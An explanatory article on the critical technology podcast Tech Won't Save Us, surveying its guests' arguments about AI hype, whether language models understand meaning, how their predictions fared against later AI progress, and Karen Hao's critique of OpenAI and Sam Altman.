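# The podcast Tech Won't Save Us on AI hype, OpenAI and Sam Altman

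## The podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence

*Tech Won't Save Us* is an interview podcast about the technology industry and the politics of its products. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, started it in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, and hosts it. Every Thursday he talks for about an hour with a guest, most often a journalist or an academic, and by late October 2026 he had released more than 350 episodes. Artificial intelligence was a minor subject until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then Marx and his guests have argued at length that the industry oversells AI, that OpenAI does harm by building ever-larger systems, and that warnings of human extinction help the companies that issue them.

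Marx had been writing about technology since 2015. He recalls in *How I became a tech critic* that one of his first pieces criticized the $10,000 edition of the Apple Watch, which he took as a sign that Apple was profiting from growing inequality. He has a master's degree in geography from McGill University, and in his first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), he attacks Silicon Valley's plans for transportation. He also writes a newsletter, *Disconnect*, and proudly calls himself a Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The *Tech Won't Save Us* website links that name to the argument that capitalism puts companies under pressure to develop technology that controls workers and puts a price on everything, and that this pressure limits what technology becomes.

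*Tech Won't Save Us* is openly left-wing. Its home page invites listeners to think about how to "dismantle oppressive technologies" and develop others for the public good. One critical listener, in a review on Apple Podcasts, proposed renaming it "socialism can't save us". The home page also quotes a *New York Times* recommendation of the show's "measured coverage" for anyone alarmed by predictions that AI will take over whole job sectors.

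Listeners pay for much of the podcast through the membership site Patreon, and get bonus interviews and access to a chat server in return. Marx says he relies on them because venture capitalists don't fund critical analysis of their own industry. His partner is *The Nation*, a progressive American magazine, which is credited in the *Tech Won't Save Us* episode notes by 11 January 2024, the date of the earliest episode in a list on the magazine's site. Since November 2025 the show has also had advertisers, including a maker of digital picture frames and several privacy services. None of them is an AI company of the kind the show criticizes.

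### The vocabulary

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other media from a prompt the user types in. It is one part of a much wider field. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, described that field to Marx as a big tent that includes image analysis, language processing and robotics. Researchers across the field use machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand.

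A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, explained the training to Marx in *Why We Must Resist AI* with the example "The cat sat on the" blank. The model assigns a probability to each word that might fill the gap. The lower the probability it gave to the right word, the bigger the penalty. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the model's network of numerical settings, adjusting each one to reduce the penalty. Developers repeat this throughout the training text. To write, the finished model predicts a word or a piece of one, adds it to the text and predicts again. Much of the guests' case depends on whether a program made this way can understand anything.

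Developers found that models improve with more data, more computing power and larger networks. The industry calls this scaling, and it is why debates about chatbots can extend to electricity and water use.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is as capable as people at most tasks. OpenAI defines it more narrowly, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Gebru told Marx that she did not know what AGI was, and that "it seems like a God to me".

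Existential risk from AI is the risk that it will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. People who worry about it often, though not always, hold the view, called longtermism, that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If their lives matter as much as ours, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction could outweigh a great deal of good done today. Marx covered longtermism before ChatGPT existed, in the *Tech Won't Save Us* episode of 20 October 2022, where the philosopher Émile Torres argued that it would not solve the real problems people face. Torres and Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they see behind the pursuit of AGI.

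### From ChatGPT to data centers

Marx told Gebru in January 2023 that the show had not talked very much about AI. He expected that to change, because the industry had lost interest in cryptocurrency and the metaverse and needed something new to get excited about. The episodes that spring were mostly about what ChatGPT was and what people wrongly took it to be. McQuillan was a guest in March, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, followed in April. In *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent w/ Emily M. Bender* (2023), she explained that she calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without meaning. The episode also covered Elon Musk's call for a pause in AI development. Torres returned in December to discuss effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

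In 2024 the podcast turned to money and power. Gebru returned in January, in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024), to discuss the tech industry's ties to Israel's war in Gaza and how AI companies had shaped regulation. Two months later, in *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024), Zitron, a newsletter writer who also runs a public relations firm, asked what consumers were getting for all the spending. He was more concerned with whether anyone needs a language model at that price than with what one is.

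That same year Marx made *Data Vampires*, a four-part series on hyperscale data centers, the halls of servers that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run for cloud computing and AI. Each part draws on several interviews instead of one long conversation. For the second part, on local opposition, Marx spoke to the Irish politician Bríd Smith and to Aurora Gómez Delgado, an organizer with the Spanish campaign Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying up my river"). By the end of November, *Tech Won't Save Us* (2024) was releasing the remaining interviews to Patreon supporters. That week's regular episode, with the nuclear policy scholar M. V. Ramana, was about whether nuclear power could meet the industry's demand for energy.

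The podcast also continued to cover its older subjects. *The Nation*'s *Tech Won't Save Us* listing includes a March 2025 episode with Gebru on AI's place in geopolitics. In May, in *Generative AI is Not Inevitable w/ Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Hanna discussed unmet promises and how people can push back. In June, the journalist Karen Hao made her case against OpenAI's pursuit of scale, including the harm it does to people and the environment. In September, the journalist Brian Merchant discussed how bosses use AI tools. The *Tech Won't Save Us* listing for 2026 includes an April episode with Karl Bode on how reporters treat tech executives and a May episode with a Philadelphia teacher on chatbots in schools.

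According to the podcast directory moon.fm, all eight weekly episodes from 3 September to 22 October 2026 either came from *Data Vampires*, which Marx reran in full, or dealt with data centers, covering their use of fossil fuels, their spread in Brazil and the lawsuits against them. The run partly reflects Marx's priorities, but it was also a book launch, and the notes to each episode included a link to order the book.

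*Hyperscale: The Ambition and Excess of Big Tech's Data Empires* came out on 20 October 2026. Marx says the book grew out of the series. Two days after publication, the writer Ingrid Burrington interviewed him about it on his own podcast, in *Too Much Computer* (2026). He argues that hyperscale data centers are a product of financialized capitalism rather than an inevitable kind of infrastructure, and he accuses the companies of hiding the social and environmental harm while they take what profit they can before the bubble bursts. The *Financial Times* longlisted the book for its business book award. Although the subject has changed, the book's conclusion still depends on the earlier episodes, because a data center is much easier to call a waste if what runs inside it is, as Zitron said in 2024, of little use.

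The main AI episodes, in order of first release:

| Date | Guest | Episode | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Timnit Gebru | *Don't Fall for the AI Hype* | "AI" is largely a marketing term, and the hype helps companies escape responsibility. |
| 9 March 2023 | Dan McQuillan | *Why We Must Resist AI* | AI systems encourage governments to rank people and to pursue austerity. |
| 13 April 2023 | Emily M. Bender | *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent* | ChatGPT is a "stochastic parrot", and the industry's language disguises that. |
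| 14 December 2023 | Émile Torres | *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley* | Accelerationism builds on the TESCREAL ideologies and shows a divide at the top of the industry. |
| 18 January 2024 | Timnit Gebru | *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* | Hype drew attention from real problems while AI companies shaped the rules. |
| 14 March 2024 | Ed Zitron | *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger* | The industry chases profit instead of making useful things, and AI is the latest case. |
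| 2024; rerun 3–24 September 2026 | Several | *Data Vampires* | Communities pay for the data centers behind Silicon Valley's plans. |
| 13 March 2025 | Timnit Gebru | *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era* | AI hype has taken on a geopolitical role. |
| 22 May 2025 | Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna | *Generative AI is Not Inevitable* | The industry keeps the public invested despite unmet promises, and people can refuse. |
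| June 2025; rerun 8 January 2026 | Karen Hao | *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale* | Sam Altman's drive for scale exploits people and the environment, and pushes out more inventive research. |
| 4 September 2025 | Brian Merchant | *Will AI Kill Your Job?* | Bosses use AI tools to cut jobs and degrade the work that remains. |
| 23 April 2026 | Karl Bode | *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism* | Journalists boost tech executives and damage public trust in the press. |

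### Who comes on, and who doesn't

Everyone in the table is a critic of the industry. That is not an accident of selection. Marx released 50 numbered episodes between 19 June 2025 and 28 May 2026, and not one of them has a guest who was there to speak for an AI company. Perhaps the least typical guest of that year was Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, and Marx called the episode *Will the Pope Be An Ally Against AI?*

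The podcast quotes the people it criticizes rather than interviewing them. The notes to *Data Vampires Redux* (2026) list four interviews for the last part of *Data Vampires*, all with critics or journalists. Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk appear only through things they had already written or said elsewhere, and they get no chance to object to how Marx and his guests interpret their words.

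Several of the critics have also worked together. Gebru and Bender co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper. Gebru's team hired Hanna at Google, and Hanna now directs research at the institute Gebru founded. Torres is Gebru's co-author on TESCREAL. These four account for half the rows in the table, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. The praise that the publishers of *Hyperscale* quote from Naomi Klein, Malcolm Harris and Karen Hao also carries less weight, because all three are former guests on the podcast.

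An absence doesn't always mean disagreement. Meredith Whittaker, who was at Google with Gebru and later became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is a prominent critic of the same companies. She is not a guest in any of those 50 episodes or in the episodes from late August to the end of October 2026, though she may have appeared earlier.

The guests differ over how much technology is worth keeping. McQuillan described himself to Marx as a "rejectionist" or abolitionist and had nothing good to say about large language models. Zitron thinks the industry delivered a lot in the 2010s, and he called Google Docs "an incredible human achievement". The January 2023 conversation addressed whether AGI might be near only through a joke from Marx ("It's going to be here in a few years, though, don't you know?"). A more doubtful interviewer would have asked why some researchers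 expected it.

Marx argues with opponents in print. When the technology journalist Casey Newton criticized AI skeptics, Marx replied in his newsletter with *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* and called Newton's piece a "diatribe".

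## What the guests mean by AI hype, and how their claims have held up

Marx's guests use "AI hype" for claims about what AI does, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence and serve the people making the claims. They are usually arguing one of three things: that "AI" is a misleading name, that language models don't understand what they write, or that the models are far less useful than promised and have nearly stopped improving. The third doesn't follow from the first two, because a program could prove a famous theorem despite a misleading name, or do somebody's job without understanding anything. The episodes move between the three, so it's easy to accept them all together.

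### "AI" as a brand

Gebru told Marx in January 2023 that she thinks of "AI" primarily as a brand. She has a doctorate from Stanford's AI Lab but didn't call herself an AI researcher until the label became fashionable. She remembered people calling much the same work "big data" before that. She partly blamed researchers, who like to name fields after what they hope to achieve. A "neural network" doesn't have to work like a brain, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a computer to have vision.

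Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" was promotional from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender argues that they needed one name for a mix of problems and wanted to keep their distance from Norbert Wiener's neighboring field, cybernetics. In StationLM's machine transcript of the episode, *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao* (2026), Hao tells Marx that McCarthy later admitted he had needed money for a summer study.

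Bender objects that the term "AI" now covers programs with little in common, such as those that predict protein shapes, play chess or match faces. She argues that the shared label makes them look like a single flexible machine, when the systems are "all purpose-built". She is right about chess engines but much less convincing about the products that most people now call AI, because a single language model can translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph.

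Gebru's more important point is about accountability. She argued that when a company persuades people it has built something with its own agency, they ask what the machine will do next instead of what the company did. Her example was the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. Lobbyists wanted an exception for general-purpose models, which would have let OpenAI promote ChatGPT as nearly godlike, tell customers not to use it for anything high-risk, and leave them liable if they did. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 doesn't include the exception in that form. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, but other laws mostly determine who pays for damage.

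A better example is a 2024 case in British Columbia. Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a tribunal that it wasn't liable. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. So companies do try what Gebru described, and it can fail. Even if a system has agency, its owner can still be held responsible for what it does, as employers are for their employees. Gebru's point is about how people talk and where their attention goes, and it doesn't depend on how capable the systems are. It probably matters more with agents that work unsupervised for a day, since they do more that their owners could disown.

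### The parrot and the octopus

Gebru told Marx that the "stochastic parrots" paper began after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Google's managers wanted to know why they didn't have the biggest model, and colleagues kept asking her team about the ethics of building one. She asked Bender whether there was a paper she could send them. There wasn't, so Bender suggested that they write one.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model should get. Most of their warnings have little to do with whether models understand language. They warned about environmental harm, which falls hardest on people who benefit least, and about collections of internet text too large for anyone to document. They wanted developers to weigh these problems first and choose their data carefully.

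Google told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response to the feedback, and that a vice president replied by asking her to confirm that she had complied. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, wrote in an email that the paper left out relevant literature. Gebru answered that it had 128 citations and that her team had sent it to many of the researchers it cited, including people likely to disagree. Google forced her out on 2 December 2020, though the company maintained that she had resigned. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and co-author, about three months after Gebru's departure.

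The affair made the paper famous and is good evidence of how a company may treat research that threatens a core product, but it has no bearing on whether language models understand anything. The relevant argument on that question is in an earlier paper, which Tech Won't Save Us also linked in the notes to Bender's April 2023 episode.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to A. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks A,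 who has only a couple of sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. She now needs advice that works, not just a plausible reply, and the octopus can't give it because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller use the story to support their argument that a language model can't learn meaning from training on text alone, however much text it gets. They define meaning as a relation between the form of language (the words and their order) and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. Text gives the model only the form. In lecture slides on the same paper, Bender adds that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone because they need interaction. The 2021 paper extends the argument to the text a model produces. Bender and her co-authors wrote that there is no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no picture of what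 the reader is thinking behind this text, and that it seems coherent because human readers are so used to finding a mind behind words.

The quickest reply to Bender is that people are parrots too. Josh Tyson's *LLM? More Like "Limited" Language Model* quotes Sam Altman's version, the tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but because the phrases mean something to them and they have something to communicate. That seems a good answer to Altman, but it doesn't address the more careful objections, which dispute her premises.

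Philosophers have long doubted that a speaker needs direct contact with a thing to talk about it. You can ask about a mathematician whose name you have only overheard, even if everything you believe about him is false, because your use of the name traces back through other speakers to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words might refer in the same way, since the model also learned them from a community of speakers. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Neither reply addresses communicative intent, so Bender could accept both and still say that there is nobody behind the model's text who intends to communicate.

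The premise that models have only form also fits current models less well. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who respects the 2021 paper, went through its definition line by line. It lists three things that language models lack, and he found the claim that they lack any picture of the reader's mind the hardest to accept. Developers now have people rate a model's answers and train it toward the ones they prefer, which adjusts the text to an imagined reader. Developers also train models on images and on whether the code they write runs, while the octopus in the story got none of this training.

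"Any model of the world" is the part of the claim that researchers can test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can build and use a model of what underlies that sequence. But Othello is a tiny closed world, and Salvaggio would accept that a language model has a model of "its own world" while denying that it refers to ours.

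In an appendix, Bender and Koller also asked the early model GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got wrong answers, and argued that no pure language model could do the task. Later in 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, a pure language model, could add two-digit numbers almost without error. Chatbots now also give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the argument can reply that the training data contains plenty about bears, while the octopus in the story had heard nothing of them. But if every success is attributed to the training data, the argument no longer rules out any behavior and can't be used to predict what the next model will fail at.

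In March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand, an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in what GPT-4 could do. Bender's case rests on what a model is and how its makers trained it. Someone who accepts her definition of meaning can conclude that ChatGPT understands nothing, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect it to be useless.

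### Promises and progress

In January 2023 Marx compared the excitement over ChatGPT with that of 2015 and 2016, when self-driving cars and automation were supposedly about to take the jobs of drivers and writers. Neither happened then, and he doubted that things would turn out the way Altman wanted people to believe this time. The comparison is a fair warning about deadlines but a weak guide to what a technology will eventually do, since by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Marx also pointed out that image generators couldn't draw hands and that ChatGPT would readily produce lies if the user framed the question right. Developers have largely fixed the hands, and the falsehoods are rarer but still occur.

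Gebru's example that day was about who is harmed by a premature announcement. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a fellow at her institute, had founded Lesan, a startup that translates several Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. When Meta published *No Language Left Behind*, which covered 200 languages, a potential investor told him that his company would die because Meta had solved the problem. Hadgu looked at Meta's data and found that for some widely spoken languages it was gibberish. Gebru was retelling a colleague's findings about a competitor, so we can't judge the quality of Meta's system from her account, but it does show how a claim can discourage investors before anyone has checked it. Gebru added that even if Meta had been right, the income would have moved from people who speak the languages to one company in one place.

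Marx had Bender and Hanna on in May 2025, just after they published *The AI Con*, a book on how to resist the industry's claims. They made much the same case that day to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press. In that interview, *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Hanna sums up their view of work by saying that AI won't take your job, but "it will make your job shittier", because people end up minding chatbots or lose a salaried post and come back as gig workers. She and Bender don't regard any of this as inevitable. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use generative AI, and unions at the publisher Ziff Davis and the news service Law360 have negotiated their own. This argument holds even if the models work well, since unions then have more reason to bargain over them.

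The evidence they gave that the tools don't work is weaker. Hanna described a coding assistant that had covered up a small error in Microsoft's software instead of fixing its cause, and cited a Danish study of 25,000 workers which, she said, had found no real gain in productivity. According to the figures quoted in the show notes for Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), users saved about 3% of their time on average, which is a small gain but more than none, and only 3 to 7% of that gain turned into higher pay. The researchers also ran their surveys in 2023 and 2024, when most people typed questions into a chatbot and hardly anyone gave whole tasks to an agent.

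A month later Hao told Marx that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all found that scaling no longer brought the gains it used to. She said that the models still broke down in mathematics and physics, though the companies pretended otherwise, and that 75% of longtime AI researchers believed the field still lacked the techniques for AGI.

Hao took the percentage from a *New York Times* article, and it originally comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them academics and just over half from North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other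 embodied systems (AAAI, 2025), so the AGI figure may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. Hao had the number about right, but she used it to support a claim that the respondents weren't asked about. A researcher could expect models to improve enormously and still doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI, which doesn't imply that the models will stop improving either.

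Hao was half right about scaling. Developers were getting less from adding text and parameters, and they had started to train models to reason through a problem in many steps, rewarding answers that a computer could check. This training also takes a great deal of computing power, so whether it counts as a new technique or another form of scaling is partly a matter of definition. Progress did not slow down, though Hao's listeners would have expected it to.

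Her remark about mathematics had some support when she made it, but it has since failed more clearly than any other prediction made on the show. *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov and colleagues (March 2025), reported that nearly all the models tested on that year's US olympiad problems scored under 5%. In July, the month after the episode, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central problem in optimization, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* GeekRadar (December 2026) reports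 in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on 4 December. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the Hirsch result and the main Poincaré one.

AI agents have also improved at programming, and now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Hanna's coding anecdote was probably fair in May 2025, but it no longer reflects what these tools can do.

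The critics still have a case on reliability, but not the one Bender made in a November 2024 lecture. She said that a model's correct answers are "just by chance" and that you might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, too many to be chance. But when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading images. A checker can catch mistakes in mathematics and code, but nothing comparable protects someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice or talks to one in a mental health crisis, two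 uses that Gebru objected to in 2023.

### What they say now

Marx replayed the Hao interview on 8 January 2026 with a new introduction. He admitted that the AI bubble hadn't popped and that it was hard to say what role generative AI would play that year. He didn't correct the remark about mathematics, although the olympiad results had come out six months earlier.

Gebru's position hasn't changed. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), published that November, she says that "magical machine gods don't exist" and describes the moment as the "same old, same old" with more money. That is at least arguable as a description of the industry's sales pitch, but it would be a strange description of what the models could do by then. Bender's position has, if anything, hardened. She told *National Geographic* that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give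 us money", a line repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). In February, in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. By August she was promoting a newsletter on how to leave the "uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance (Bender, 2026).

Mitchell and Salvaggio have shifted more. In 2026 Mitchell published her own update on the parrot metaphor, titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. This may be a narrower denial than it sounds, since the original paper applied the phrase to language models, not to AI in general. Salvaggio no longer likes the metaphor, for practical reasons. In his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, he reprints a post complaining that if you use it, "you get a hundred AI bros telling you it's not how it works". Bender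 challenged him publicly, and he concluded that they had mostly been talking past each other.

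## The case against OpenAI's business and Sam Altman's promises

Karen Hao's case against OpenAI starts with its founding in 2015, when Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others set it up as a nonprofit lab that promised to share its research. Hao spent time there in 2019 for a magazine profile and found it secretive, with executives who kept telling her that they had to be first. In the June 2025 episode, *We All Suffer From OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, which Marx (2025) presents as the story of a "new empire", she explained how she thinks the nonprofit became that empire.

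Hao argues that Altman works out what is holding OpenAI back and reshapes the company to get past it. At first it needed talent, but Google employed most of the best researchers and could outbid a nonprofit, so Altman offered them a higher purpose. He asked Sutskever, who was at Google, if he wanted to do more than build products for a company. Sutskever joined, and others followed. About a year and a half later, the executives decided that they needed to build much bigger models to stay ahead, which required capital. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By then, Hao argues, the nonprofit's ideals had served their purpose and were easy to drop.

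OpenAI published some of the best evidence for this in March 2024, in response to a lawsuit from Musk. In a January 2016 email to the other founders, Sutskever wrote that they could stop sharing the science later, though sharing was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". So at least one founder saw openness partly as a hiring tool within a month of the launch. It's harder to show that the whole mission was a hiring tool, because people who sincerely wanted a nonprofit and then discovered what computing power cost might have made the same decisions.

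OpenAI has since moved further from its original form. The for-profit arm it created in 2019 capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and made the arm a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. This gives it formal control, but the last board to use such control against Altman fired him and had to take him back within five days.

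Hao insists that pursuing scale was also a choice. Sutskever believed that enough computing power could reproduce human intelligence, and Altman had spent years at the startup accelerator Y Combinator thinking about how to make everything many times larger. Other researchers, she says, were getting good results from small, carefully cleaned datasets that poorer organizations could afford. Once companies were competing on data and computing power, only the richest could take part, and they hired so many researchers that other approaches suffered. Nobody has built anything like ChatGPT from a small dataset, though, so her alternative means doing without such a system. She accepts that and prefers systems built for one task, because their developers can foresee how they will fail.

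### Data workers in Kenya, water in South America

OpenAI trained its models on much of the English-language internet, which was far too large to check beforehand, so it had to control the models' output. It contracted workers in Kenya to label examples for a filter. They read some of the worst text on the internet, along with similar text that OpenAI generated with its own models, and sorted it by type and severity, including whether sexual content involved children. Hao told Marx about one of these workers, Mophat Okinyi, whose personality changed while he was on the sexual content team. He couldn't explain the job to his wife. She left with his stepdaughter and texted him that she didn't understand the man he had become.

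Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that these workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. OpenAI called the labeling a necessary step in limiting violent and sexual content. Hao replies that it is necessary only for a company that trains on polluted data. She has good evidence of the harm. A smaller dataset is one remedy, but OpenAI could also have trained the same model while insisting on better pay, shorter exposure and proper counseling.

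Her environmental example was Montevideo, where the authorities mixed salty water into the public supply during a drought in 2023. People too poor to buy bottled water had to drink it. Google was planning a data center in the area at the time. Daniel Pena, a researcher, sued the environment ministry for its water use figures and learned that the data center would use two million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use.

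The blogger Andy Masley thinks this gives readers no sense of proportion. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he estimates that the data center would have used about 0.3% of the city's supply, because Google's facilities tend to use far less water than their maximum. Even two million gallons would have been about 1.5%. Late in 2023 Google switched the design to waterless cooling and cut the project to a third of its size, so the data center took no water during the drought. The lawsuit and the protests probably contributed to the change, which supports Hao's view that communities can win these fights.

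Masley also found a serious mistake in Hao's book, *Empire of AI*. She had written that another proposed Google data center, in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. He pointed out that this would mean each resident used only about 0.2 liters a day, less than a person needs to drink. Hao (2025) traced the error to a government document that mislabeled cubic meters as liters, took full responsibility and corrected the sentence. It now says that the data center could use more water than the whole population. She calculates the difference at about 4.5%.

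Hao and Masley still disagree about that number because it assumes Google would draw the maximum all year. Masley expects Google to draw about a fifth of that, based on its site in Oregon with a similar permit. Hao answers that researchers haven't agreed on how far below the maximum to estimate, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. She also corrected her statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year globally by 2027. That figure is for withdrawals, and power plants return most of what they withdraw. The study she cited put consumption at about a tenth of it. Masley praised the corrections.

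Neither figure came up on the podcast. Her argument there has a bigger problem, which is that both data centers were Google's and the Chilean plan dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They are therefore evidence about big data centers in general, not about the effects of OpenAI's choice of scale. Her book has a more relevant case from Iowa, where Microsoft's data centers used 11.5 million gallons, 6% of the local district's water, in one month of GPT-4's training. Masley compares that to the water needs of 14 acres of corn. Both comparisons are fair, but the 6% figure matters more to anyone who shares the district's supply.

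### What Altman tells people

Some people who had worked with Altman told Hao he was the Steve Jobs of his generation, and others called him a manipulative liar, depending mostly on whether they liked his goals. So she stopped asking for opinions and instead asked more than 90 OpenAI people what Altman had told them in particular meetings about what the company was doing and why. When she compared the answers, she found that OpenAI's "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and its "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity, each thought Altman was one of them.

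This method is sensible because a listener's memory of a specific statement is easier to check than a verdict on someone's character. But the example she gave Marx doesn't prove much on its own, since somebody who honestly believes that AGI could go wonderfully or terribly will sound like an ally to both camps. Pairs of statements that can't both be true would be better evidence, but she gave none in the interview. OpenAI declined to cooperate with *Empire of AI*, and Altman has criticized it on social media.

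The board that fired Altman in November 2023 made more specific charges, saying he had not been "consistently candid". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts that he returned within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from Microsoft and other backers. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed the board about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, found a breakdown in trust but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

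Hao thinks the conflict between boomers and doomers combined that November with a wider unease about whether Altman could be trusted to lead OpenAI in the direction he claimed. She told Marx that many founders are loose with the truth, but that it mattered more among people who thought humanity's survival was at stake. She doesn't fully side with the board, because it made mistakes and barely explained itself. She is most bothered that a handful of people would have made the decision whichever side won.

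In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run rival AI companies, which is a reason for caution, but they wrote the memos while they were still at OpenAI. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credits Altman for giving the reporters numerous interviews.

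He replied on his blog a few days later, after an attack on his home. TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend* quotes him calling the article "incendiary" and saying he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He also admitted that he was "conflict averse" and had handled the dispute with the old board badly. That is close to a friendly description of the same habit, since people who hate conflict often tell others what they want to hear.

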